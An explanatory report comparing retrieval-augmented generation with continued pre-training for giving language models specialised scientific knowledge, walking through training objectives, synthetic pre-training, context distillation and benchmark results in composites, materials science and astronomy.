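# Retrieval-augmented generation versus continued pre-training for specialised scientific reasoning

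## What are the two ways of giving a language model specialised knowledge?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is trained on an enormous collection of general text, so it can easily summarise a report or explain photosynthesis. It does less well on questions from a narrow technical field, such as fusion physics or the design of carbon-fibre parts, because the general collection contains little of the relevant literature and none of a company's private files. Engineers have two main ways to add the missing knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection when someone asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds. Continued pre-training (CPT) trains the model further on text from the field, so that it can answer without consulting documents.

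### Tokens, weights and the context window

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to the researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Common words are usually single tokens, while rare technical terms are split into several. At each step, the model uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. This calculation depends on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

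Training sets a model's weights. A training program gives the model a stretch of real text, takes the probability *p* that the model assigned to the actual next token, and computes a loss of −log *p*. In Barolo's example, a model might give "participants" 8% and "students" 3% after the words "The study found that". The loss is about 2.5 if the next word is "participants" and about 3.5 if it is "students". The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. After training, the model can use what it learned without being given a document, and researchers call this its parametric knowledge.

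Everything else reaches the model through its context, the text that accompanies a question. The maximum length of the context, called the context window, was 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, counting question and answer together. Text in the context affects the current answer but does not change the weights.

General training covers specialised fields thinly, partly because most of the training data is web pages. They make up 85.3% of Dolma, an open training collection of three trillion tokens that Barolo describes. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) adds that general models use much of their capacity for web text, many languages and casual conversation. Scientific models draw on open databases such as arXiv and Semantic Scholar, as *SciLaD* (2025) notes, but professionals also search material that never appears there, such as the company intranets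 and restricted databases mentioned in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026).

Training text also has an end date. GPT-5's was 30 September 2024, more than ten months before its release. Any model whose training text ends before June 2026 was not trained on NCAMP's *Hexcel M91/IM8-GP 6K ZB Fabric 145gsm with 40% RC* (2026), which contains 360 pages of test data on a new carbon fabric.

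### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing*, built a plain system of this kind for industrial 3D printing. Their collection held more than 250 research articles, about 150 process guidelines, 120 material datasheets, some 50 standards and a few dozen book chapters. The work proceeds in this order:

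1. Software extracts the text of each document and cuts it into chunks of fixed length. Neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence on a boundary survives whole in at least one of them.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system stores the vectors in an index. It does this once, before anyone asks anything.
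3. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest chunks. A common score is the dot product φ(x)·φ(d): multiply the question's numbers by the chunk's numbers, pair by pair, and add up the results. The search component, or retriever, keeps the *k* best chunks, the "top-k".
4. Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that takes the question together with each candidate chunk and reorders the shortlist. This is more accurate than comparing ready-made vectors and much slower, so it makes sense only for a shortlist.
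5. The system pastes the surviving passages and the question into one prompt.
6. The language model writes its answer from that prompt.

Some retrievers match words instead of meanings. The usual formula, BM25, scores chunks by the terms they share with the question and gives rare terms more weight. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of retriever, and many systems combine them.

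*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RAG the default for questions about company documents. The survey also notes that if the retriever supplies the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. Such errors are easy to make in technical collections because many of the documents are nearly identical.

### How continued pre-training differs from fine-tuning

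Continued pre-training resumes next-token training of a finished model on raw text from one field, such as papers, manuals and reports, without added questions or answers. It uses the same loss as before and adjusts the weights to fit the field's vocabulary and facts. Many papers call the method domain-adaptive pre-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss, but on examples that pair a question or instruction with the desired answer. It mainly teaches a model to respond to requests, because a model fresh from pre-training tends to treat a question as text to continue. Projects therefore often follow continued pre-training with SFT. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes Prospero, a model for inertial confinement fusion, in which a driver such as a powerful laser compresses a capsule of fuel. The team at Los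 Alamos National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA first trained an existing model on about 1.3 million scientific documents, some 17 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on 1,048,592 question-and-answer samples, of which 180,253 concerned fusion and the rest mathematics and general science.

Authors do not always distinguish between the terms. Sagor and colleagues describe their weight-trained model as "fine-tuned on raw domain text" in one place and as the product of supervised learning in another, so it is unclear which method they tested.

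Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, write a RAG answer as *y* = M(*x*, R(*x*, K); θ), where *x* is the question, R(*x*, K) is the text retrieved from the collection K, and M is the model, whose weights θ stay fixed. Continued pre-training changes θ and leaves the input alone. Retrieval needs no training, but it slows every answer and depends on the quality of the search. Continued pre-training takes a lot of computation at the start and again at every update, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses older abilities as new text changes its weights. Radha and colleagues also found it difficult to trace a statement from a model trained this way back to its source document, whereas a reader can check a retrieved passage directly.

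### Some history

Both methods took their present shape in 2020. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation for a system that generated text conditioned on retrieved Wikipedia passages. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits them with popularising the approach and an earlier system, REALM, with building retrieval into pre-training. The 2020 version weighted its predictions from each passage by the probability of retrieving that passage, P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*d*|*x*) P(*y*|*x*,*d*), where *x* is the input, *y* the output and *d* a passage. Most current pipelines instead join the passages together. Also in 2020, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, continued training an existing model on text from biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews, and named the practice domain-adaptive pre-training.

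### One question by both routes

Suppose an aircraft parts designer uses a laminate of AS4 carbon fibre in 8552 epoxy resin. Its fabric is an 8-harness satin, in which each yarn passes over seven others and under one. A supplier offers a plain weave instead, in which each yarn passes over one and under one. How would the change affect the laminate's tensile strength along the warp, the fabric's lengthwise yarns?

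Part of the answer is in the purchasing specifications for such materials published by NCAMP, a materials-testing programme at Wichita State University. NCAMP's *NMS 128/4 Rev A* (2022) requires every specimen of the satin laminate to reach at least 113.7 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch, here about 784 megapascals). For a tape of the same fibre and resin, with all its fibres running in one direction, NCAMP's *NMS 128/1 Rev B* (2013) sets the minimum at 212 ksi. A model cannot derive these numbers from first principles, so it must either recall them or find them in its context.

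A second part calls for the known principle that yarns bend where they cross, and bent fibres carry tension less well than straight ones. Tewani, Cyvas and colleagues (2024), in *Arχi-Textile Composites*, describe the standard measure, n_g, which is the number of warp yarns intertwined with a single crosswise yarn. It is 2 for plain weave and 8 for this satin. A lower n_g means more bending, or crimp, and worse mechanical properties, so the plain weave should be weaker.

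The tape's limit is 212 ksi. A balanced fabric has only about half its fibres along the load, so its expected limit is about 106 ksi before any allowance for crimp. The satin's limit is slightly higher, at 113.7 ksi, so the effect of its few bends is too small to show up in these figures, which are acceptance thresholds with their own margins for scatter, not average strengths. A yarn in the plain weave changes sides four times as often, so the plain weave should be weaker than the satin, but the two specifications aren't enough to calculate by how much. Attributing the whole 46% gap between tape and satin to crimp, without first halving the tape's limit, would make the predicted strength of the plain weave far too low.

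The question thus requires a model to recall a fact, apply a principle and chain several steps. Experiments suggest that models can do one of these but fail at another.

- *Recall without chaining.* *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on facts they had already memorised. After fine-tuning on one-step questions, a small model of the GPT-2 design answered 94% of those correctly and 1% of the questions that joined two or three facts. Current models chain far better than GPT-2, so the result carries over only in kind: storing facts does not by itself bring the ability to combine them.
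- *Missing facts.* *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) looked at medical questions that small models always got wrong. Supplying background knowledge corrected 20% of them, while longer deliberation corrected under 7%. On law questions, a model with the rule in front of it could still choose the wrong option, which is a failure of application.
- *Formula versus number.* In the fusion benchmark of Radha and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score of the 22 models. It scored 73.0 out of 100 where the task was to write down the relevant equation, and 58.9 where it had to work out a number. Numerical questions were the hardest type for every model.

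With retrieval, the answer to the designer's question depends on the collection. *Hexcel 8552S AS4 Plain Weave Fabric Prepreg 193 gsm & 38% RC* (Marlett, 2011) reports test data for a plain weave of AS4 in the 8552S version of the resin. If the right table from that report reaches the context, the model can look up the answer instead of inferring it. If the collection lacks the report, the retriever may return the satin specification, which supplies a fact but leaves the reasoning to the model. It may also return NCAMP's *Toray Advanced Composites TC380 T800HB 6K 2x2 Twill 200gsm with 40% RC* (2025), which covers a woven carbon fabric with a different fibre and resin. Its wording closely matches the question, but its strength values are wrong for this laminate.

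After continued pre-training on the composites literature, the model can recall the principle about crimp without a search, because many papers state it in different wordings. It may not recall the threshold of 113.7 ksi correctly, because that number probably appears in very few documents, and Barolo warns that models are unreliable on exact items such as dates and citations. Keeping facts in the documents and principles in the weights is a reasonable first guess, but a retrieved textbook page can also supply a principle, and a model can recall a number that its training text repeats often enough.

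### How researchers score the difference

A closed-book test gives the model the question alone. An open-book test adds documents to the context. Radha and colleagues, for example, tested two models both ways on the same 250 fusion questions, with the same panel of judges. A gold passage, such as the plain-weave table in Marlett's report, contains the evidence for the correct answer. A distractor is a passage that does not help, and a hard negative is a distractor that closely resembles the question, as the Toray report does.

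Added passages may correct some of a model's answers and spoil others. Average scores combine these effects, so two rates are used to measure them separately. The fix rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong closed-book (without passages) that it gets right with passages. The break rate is the share of questions it gets right closed-book that it gets wrong with passages. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the same two ratios to score attempts at correcting answers about images.

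If *a* is the closed-book accuracy, *f* the fix rate (the share of wrong answers that become right) and *b* the break rate (the share of right answers that become wrong), the open-book accuracy is *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. With a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 10%, a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right closed-book gains 18 and loses 4, ending at 54. A model that starts at 90 gains 3 and loses 9, ending at 84. It would need a fix rate nine times its break rate to stay at 90.

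## How does continued pre-training put a domain into the weights, and how much does it gain?

How well continued pre-training works depends mainly on how much text a field has and how often that text repeats each fact. Plain continued pre-training can work for a field with billions of tokens of published papers, but usually not for a company with a few hundred documents, because plain training on a small collection teaches a model little and can even make it worse.

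### The training objective

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, write the objective as the average, over all documents *d* in the collection, of

Σₜ −log P(*d*ₜ | *d*₁ … *d*ₜ₋₁)

where *d*ₜ is the token at position *t* and P is the probability that the model gives it after the tokens before it. They call this fine-tuning, although training on raw documents is continued pre-training.

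The pre-training loss gives every token the same weight. In the sentence "The minimum warp tensile strength is 113.7 ksi", the number takes up only a few tokens, although it is the part an engineer would look up. A model can lower its loss on a thousand such sentences by learning how specifications are worded, while still predicting the numbers poorly. The loss also trains the model to predict each token only from the text before it, which limits the questions the model can answer later.

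### Corpus size, replay and fine-tuning

Earlier projects used a lot of text. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists 14.9 billion unique tokens for the medical model HEAL, 50 to 55 billion for the mathematics model Llemma, and 520 to 620 billion for Code Llama. The fusion model Prospero used about 17 billion, which is near the lower end of this range.

In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their data preparation in unusual detail. They adapted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), to materials science. For each paper they used the publisher's own file if there was one, otherwise the PDF, otherwise the abstract. They removed reference lists, page headers and copyright lines, and dropped duplicates and retracted papers. That left 1.58 million documents, which they joined end to end and cut into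 blocks of 4,096 tokens. Training ran for 10,433 steps of 256 blocks each, or 10.94 billion tokens in total.

A fifth of those tokens came from general web pages, encyclopaedias, program code and mathematics, to keep the model's older abilities in use, a practice called replay. In trials on small models, training without replay steadily damaged general abilities, especially Chinese, mathematics and coding, and a 10% share was too small to prevent this. Shares of 15% to 25% had little effect on how well the models learned the materials text, so the team settled on 20%. Yang and colleagues managed with 10% when they trained Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, giving each batch a one-in-ten chance of being general text.

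Supervised fine-tuning comes last. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 250 million tokens of ordinary conversations. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, their model won no comparisons before this step and 6.25% after it, close to the 7.7% of the older Llama 2 Chat 13B. Chen and colleagues used 133,101 examples, about 23,000 of them on materials. A larger model wrote the materials questions from papers, then had to answer them without the papers. For examples with written-out reasoning, they kept only chains that ended in the right answer.

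### What the model forgets

Starting from a finished chat model doesn't necessarily avoid the need for fine-tuning, because continued pre-training can weaken what the model learned in post-training, the stage in which its developer teaches it to follow instructions and reason at length. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained four finished models on 5,000 synthetic news stories that contradicted what the models had learned, and separately on 3,226 biomedical documents. In one case, plain next-token training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by nearly 15 points on a test of instruction following and by more than 25 points on mathematics.

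The more post-training had improved a skill, the more that skill declined, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier gain and the later loss. Skills that post-training had barely changed, such as broad factual knowledge, hardly suffered. The paper's conclusion is that next-token training pulls a finished model back towards its state before post-training. Penalising the model for drifting from its original outputs did not help much. LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of additional weights, often reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new domain.

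A project can therefore start from the base model and do its own post-training, which few organisations can do as well as a large developer, or start from the finished model and risk losing some of what the developer added. Chen and colleagues report little overall damage. Their model's average on six general benchmarks rose from 79.0 to 79.8, although it lost 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But none of the six measures instruction following, which was among the worst-hit skills in the experiments of Padmanabhan and colleagues.

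### Why a model can store a fact and fail to recall it

Suppose a test report contains the sentence "The warp tensile strength of the M91 fabric is", followed by a number. Repeated training on that sentence teaches the model to produce the number after exactly those words. A designer might ask, "How strong is Hexcel's new IM8 cloth along its lengthwise yarns?" This question shares hardly any words with the sentence, and no training step has linked its wording to the number. The model has stored the fact well enough to complete the sentence, but not to answer the question.

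Continued pre-training can teach a model a fact by repeating it in different wordings. If hundreds of texts state a material's strength differently, the only thing they have in common is the link between the material and its strength, so learning that link becomes the easiest way to lower the loss. Yang and colleagues put the requirement at hundreds to thousands of varied statements of each fact. Textbook principles probably appear often enough, but a limit from a single specification does not.

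The reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, is a related failure. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot supply A when asked about B. Training on "M91 is the resin in Hexcel's new IM8 fabric" raises the probability of the description after the name, but not the probability of the name after the description, which the model needs to answer "Which resin does Hexcel's new IM8 fabric use?" This matters for technical data because a datasheet usually lists properties after the product's name, while a designer often starts from the required properties and looks for a product. When the sentence is in the context, the model can answer questions in either direction.

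### Synthetic continued pre-training

Yang and colleagues proposed a way to give a small collection the variety it lacks. Their method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to write many new texts about the same documents and then trains on those texts:

1. A language model (GPT-4 in the main experiment) receives a document and lists its important entities, meaning people, places, objects and concepts. For a composites handbook, the list might include "8-harness satin", "crimp" and "warp tensile strength".
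2. A program picks two or three entities from the list and asks the language model to explain how they are related in that document. The request includes the document, which helps to keep the new text true to it.
3. The program repeats the request for every pair of entities and for some of the triples. A document with 40 entities has 780 pairs, so each entity appears in many texts, beside a different partner each time.
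4. Ordinary continued pre-training then runs on all the new texts, with replay.

EntiGraph expanded a collection of 265 articles and short books, mostly fiction and journalism, from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Training Llama 3 8B on two passes over the expanded text took about 41 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles, with four options each. Each question named the article and its author, and the model could not see the text. The model got 39.49% right before continued pre-training and 56.22% after training on EntiGraph's texts. Training on the original articles instead lowered accuracy below 39.49%. The paper suggests that heavy training on such narrow text may have harmed the model's general English, and that seeing only one wording of each fact taught it little. Training on repeated paraphrases of the articles,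 up to 38 million tokens, raised accuracy much more slowly than EntiGraph did. Paraphrases change the wording but keep the same facts together, whereas EntiGraph also combines facts from different parts of a document.

GPT-4 may simply have passed on its own knowledge of the articles. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) tested this by replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one in training. Accuracy was lower at every size of synthetic corpus, but it rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens the trained model beat GPT-4's closed-book score of 51.30%. The method also raised accuracy on 15 transcripts of technical lectures, from 48.26% to 53.87%. This gain is much smaller, but the lectures are closer to the material an engineering firm would have.

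The same work includes a simple mathematical model of why rewriting helps. It treats knowledge as a set of links between entities, and assumes that a model knows only the links it has trained on. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, training on the originals teaches those two links, and a synthetic text about A and C adds a third. After *t* synthetic texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

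*p* + *C*(1 − Σₖ μ(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

Here *p* is the share of links that the source states outright, and *C* is the share of entity pairs that some chain of stated links connects. Some types of link are more likely than others to appear in any one synthetic text, so *a*ₖ is the chance that a link of type *k* appears, and μ(*k*) is the proportion of links of that type. As *t* grows, the last term shrinks to zero and knowledge levels off at *p* + *C*. Synthetic text can therefore bring out what the documents imply but cannot add a measurement that they lack. The formula closely fits the measured accuracies, which were still rising at 455 million tokens. Over most of the range, each doubling of the text raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

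### The same corpus with retrieval

Yang and colleagues also built a retrieval system over the same articles, with a commercial embedding model and reranker, and tuned its settings separately for each model.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.22% | 62.60% |

Retrieval added 20.86 points to the untrained model's score, and EntiGraph training added 16.73, or 80% as much. If the two gains had added together, the combination would have reached 77%. It reached 62.60%, only 2.25 points more than retrieval alone, so the two methods mostly help with the same questions.

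The conditions favoured retrieval. The questions gave the article's title and author, and the system had labelled each chunk with the same details for its source article, so the top eight chunks included one from the right article for 99.63% of questions. Searches in technical collections are seldom that easy. However, a chunk from the right article may not contain the answer, and a small model can misread one that does. GPT-4 scored 86.09% with the whole article in its context, so many of Llama 3 8B's remaining errors were in reading and reasoning.

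### False statements after training on new facts

A model that has trained on a document without properly learning its content can still write about it at length, adding false claims. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise articles from the title and author alone, then used GPT-4 to split each summary into claims and check them against the article. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original articles made more false claims and hardly any more of the important true ones. The EntiGraph model, like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, added important true claims with only a small rise in false ones. The comparison had no Llama model without the extra training, so it doesn't show that training on the articles raised the rate of false claims.

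The model that writes synthetic text may invent things. For the thesis, Yang and co-authors checked 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph corpus. About half were matters of opinion. Of the factual ones, 94.4% had support in the source article, so about four out of 70 did not. That is a good rate for essays on fiction and journalism, but Yang expects more errors with harder material such as research papers. In a corpus of material strengths, a model would learn an invented value that recurs in several synthetic texts as easily as a real one.

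### Distilling documents into weights

A newer family of methods trains a model to imitate its own open-book answers. Researchers call it context distillation, and it involves a teacher and a student, which often start as copies of the same model. The teacher has a document *d* in its context when it answers a question *q*, and the student has only the question. Training adjusts the student to minimise

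KL[ P_teacher(*y* | *d*, *q*) ‖ P_student(*y* | *q*) ]

where *y* is the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two agree. The student thus learns what the document would have changed in its answers. This should disturb older skills less than next-token training, because the target comes from the model's own behaviour.

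Padmanabhan and colleagues developed DiSC, a method that trains on raw documents without needing questions about them. It picks a sentence in a document, which the teacher predicts with all the earlier sentences in its context and the student predicts without them. In the case where plain training had lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and over 25 on mathematics, DiSC kept both drops under 5 points, and the model learned more of the new domain. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the student first writes its own answer without the document, and training then moves each token's probabilities towards the teacher's.

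Other work gives each document its own small set of weights. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has a teacher answer synthetic questions about a document, then trains a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, on the answers. The student uses that adapter to answer new questions without the document. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, improves both roles, so the teacher learns to write answers that leave the student better informed. With the four-billion-weight Qwen3.5-4B and 270 training documents, the better variant of RoDeL beat the same procedure with untrained roles by 20.8 points on the two datasets that supplied the training documents. It beat the best rival method by 9.6 points, or 27.7%, which implies scores of about 44 for RoDeL and 35 for the rival.

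Speed is the main practical obstacle. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that training separately on each new document is too slow for interactive use, and replaces it with a single mapping, trained in advance, that handles any new document. Adapters for single documents also bring back part of the search problem, because the system must choose the right one from thousands for each question. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines successful distillation as making the model behave as if the document were in its context. By that definition, even perfect distillation can only match perfect retrieval, including the wrong answers that come from misreading the document.

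### FrontierMat

The strongest recent result for domain training combines all these techniques. *FrontierMat*, published in October 2026, contains 330 multiple-choice problems from academic and industrial materials research. Most require the model to infer a result it is not given. One problem lists the compressive strengths of carbon-fibre composites with braided yarns running in four, five and seven directions (220, 290 and 226 megapascals at a braiding angle of 40 degrees), and the model must predict the strength with six. The measured value was 328 megapascals, higher than with five or seven directions, so simple interpolation would fail.

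All the models answered closed-book. The official Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 36.7%, and it scored 55.4% after continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and then distillation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, scored 53.7%. The 1.7-point lead is too small to show that the adapted model is better, since the confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 48.9% to 58.4%. The adapted model has 35 billion weights and uses only three billion of them at a time.

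Chen and colleagues added two techniques to the usual method. First, they reweighted the training text. They sorted the materials text into 99 groups and gave a stronger model samples from each to read. They then measured how much each sample improved that model's answers to 786 test questions, compared with the same sample with its words shuffled. Groups that helped more appeared more often in training. Second, they used context distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model received the evidence for a problem and the model in training learned to match its answers without the evidence. Separate modules learned from evidence at different scales, from atoms to whole components.

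They tested what each technique added on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Training of Qwen3.5-0.8B | New questions written from unseen papers | FrontierMat |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training and fine-tuning, text in natural proportions | 35.9% | 18.0% |
| The same, with reweighted text | 39.4% | 18.3% |
| The same as the first row, then distillation into one module | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| The same as the first row, then distillation into separate modules by scale | 59.4% | 20.5% |

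Reweighting added 0.3 points on FrontierMat, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.1, so it may have added nothing. Distillation added a statistically significant 2.5 points, but the test detected no advantage for separate modules over a single one. A model of the student's size cannot reliably read long evidence, so the teacher was a 35-billion-weight model instead of a copy of the student. The trial therefore provides little evidence about self-distillation. It also had no version without continued pre-training, so its results don't show how much the 10.94 billion tokens contributed to the large model's gain.

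Some of that gain may have come from learning how to take the test. In 232 of the problems, more than one option is correct. A complete selection scores 1, an incomplete one scores 0.5, and any selection that includes a wrong option scores 0. Adaptation raised the score on these problems from 16.1% to 38.3%, which accounts for about 15.6 of the 18.7 points gained overall. The adapted model chose all the correct options plus a wrong one on 5% of these problems, against 19% for GPT-6 Astra and 35% to 49% for the other four general models. Its fine-tuning examples included true-or-false judgements on each option and 3,400 items in a matching format, which would teach it to avoid adding wrong options. But the model also improved on two public materials tests, by 8.6 points on MSQA and 14.0 on MatSciBench, so it learned more than test technique.

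The study has no RAG baseline in its main text or appendices. This is a serious omission because many of the problems come from published papers. Chen and colleagues kept the problems, their answers and all papers from 2026 onwards out of training. They do not report removing the older papers behind the problems, so the model may have trained on some of the studies whose results it had to infer. A search over the same collection might have found those studies directly.

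### Specialised models against stronger general ones

Results in astronomy are less favourable. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 204 text-only questions from the US astronomy Olympiad. A typical question asks for the radius of an "atom" in which only gravity holds an electron to a neutron. GPT-5 marked each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the answers from five of the models as a check.

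| Model | Type | Marked by GPT-5 | Marked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.708 | 0.694 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General, open-weight | 0.654 | 0.669 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.333 | 0.363 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General, open-weight | 0.328 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General, open-weight | 0.260 | not marked |

Specialisation helped AstroSage 70B, which beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the nearest general model of its size, by 0.074, or about 15 questions out of 204. That gain is only a sixth of the gap between the Llama model and GPT-5.5, which ran without extra reasoning effort. AstroSage was level with GPT-OSS 20B, a general model less than a third of its size, when GPT-5 marked the answers, and well behind it when Claude did. Among the smaller models, AstroLLaMA 3 8B scored 0.083, below the general Llama 3 8B Instruct's 0.120.

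Lama and colleagues warn against judging domain training by this result, because none of the astronomy models started from one of the strongest current models. The difference in starting models probably explains much of the contrast with *FrontierMat*, where Qwen3.5-35B-A3B began 17.0 points behind GPT-6 Astra and gained 18.7. In astronomy, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was 0.449 behind GPT-5.5, and no reported gain from specialisation comes close to that. A specialised model's advantage also shrinks with each new generation of general models unless someone repeats the training on a newer model.

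The gain also depends on the kind of question. Olympiad problems use physics that any general model has seen many times in training, and their difficulty lies in the derivation and arithmetic, which training on more astronomy papers does little to improve. *FrontierMat* questions concern how particular materials behaved in particular experiments, and papers in the field contain such results. On MaScQA, a materials test based on a graduate entrance examination, the official Qwen model already scored 94.8%, and adaptation raised this to 94.9%.

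An organisation can keep its data private by running an open-weight model on its own computers. This is a common argument for specialised models, but it is a better argument for open weights, since the general-purpose GPT-OSS 120B is also open-weight and scored almost twice as high as AstroSage 70B.

A specialised model has its clearest advantage over general models on facts that were rare or absent in their training data. In the experiment with 265 articles, Llama 3 8B scored 56.22% closed-book after EntiGraph training, against 51.30% for GPT-4, a far more capable model in general. But GPT-4 scored 86.09% when given the article. An organisation that can give its documents to a strong general model should therefore compare a specialised model with the general model's open-book score.

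## What happens when the two methods are tested against each other?

Researchers who have tested retrieval and training on the same questions disagree about which works better. Retrieval won the early tests easily. In some later tests, the best score came from a fine-tuned model, or from a specialised model that did slightly worse when given passages to read. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental setup, especially which documents the retriever could search and what kind of training it was compared with.

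### Retrieval against plain training

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, was one of the first direct comparisons. The researchers tested three seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2, and gave each the same Wikipedia articles through both continued pre-training and retrieval. For continued pre-training, which they called unsupervised fine-tuning, they split the articles into 256-token blocks and trained the models to predict the next token for up to five passes over the text. For retrieval, they left the weights unchanged and used an embedding model to select up to five chunks to place before each question. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the option to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

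The team took some of the questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, choosing five subjects that depend more on facts than on reasoning: anatomy, astronomy, college biology, college chemistry and prehistory. They tested each of the three models on each subject with and without five worked examples in the prompt, which makes 30 comparisons between retrieval and training. Retrieval beat training in 28 of them, and in the other two Llama 2 did one or two points better with training. On anatomy without worked examples, Mistral got 55.6% right with neither method, 57.0% after training and 68.1% with retrieval.

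GPT-4 wrote the remaining 910 questions, which covered US events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Retrieval outperformed continued pre-training by a much larger margin on these questions.

| Model | Closed-book | Trained on the articles | Trained on the articles and ten paraphrases | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
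| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

The MMLU scores for retrieval are slightly inflated, because Ovadia and colleagues tried one to five chunks, reported the best setting for each task, and found no pattern for choosing the number in advance. For Mistral on anatomy, retrieval averages 63.8% over the five settings, still well above the 57.0% from training. For Orca 2 on the same questions, it averages 61.3%, against 60.0% from training, so most of retrieval's reported lead there came from choosing the number of chunks after seeing the results. In the events test, GPT-4 wrote every question from a chunk in the collection, so the collection always contained the evidence.

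Training was also at a disadvantage, because each fact appeared in only one wording. The loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass over the text, a sign that the models were memorising sentences. Llama 2's accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose steadily as the team added paraphrases, but they stopped at ten, whereas EntiGraph expanded its articles about 350-fold. They also did no supervised fine-tuning afterwards, which they suggest might have helped. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns little from a few passes over a small collection, but much weaker evidence about longer training on varied text.

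In January 2026, a different team from the one behind EntiGraph repeated the comparison with harder questions. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on more than 10,000 four-option multi-hop questions, which require a model to join two or more facts. The questions were about events of 2024, too recent to be in the models' pre-training data. The study also added supervised fine-tuning as a third method.

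| Model | Closed-book | Plain continued pre-training | With retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The methods ranked in the same order on QASC, an established set of eight-option science questions. Across seven scientific fields and three models, plain training changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +2.1 points. Retrieval added 24 to 36 points, and supervised fine-tuning reached 78% to 87% accuracy.

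The win for supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. To build the events test, the researchers cut the event descriptions into 200-token pieces and asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to write two questions each about every piece. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's. For most test questions, the training set therefore contained similar questions about the same few sentences, and the paper reports no check for near-duplicates. The result could also count as a success for synthetic training text, since anyone with a document collection can ask a model to write questions about every passage, but performance in practice would then depend on how closely users' questions resemble the generated ones.

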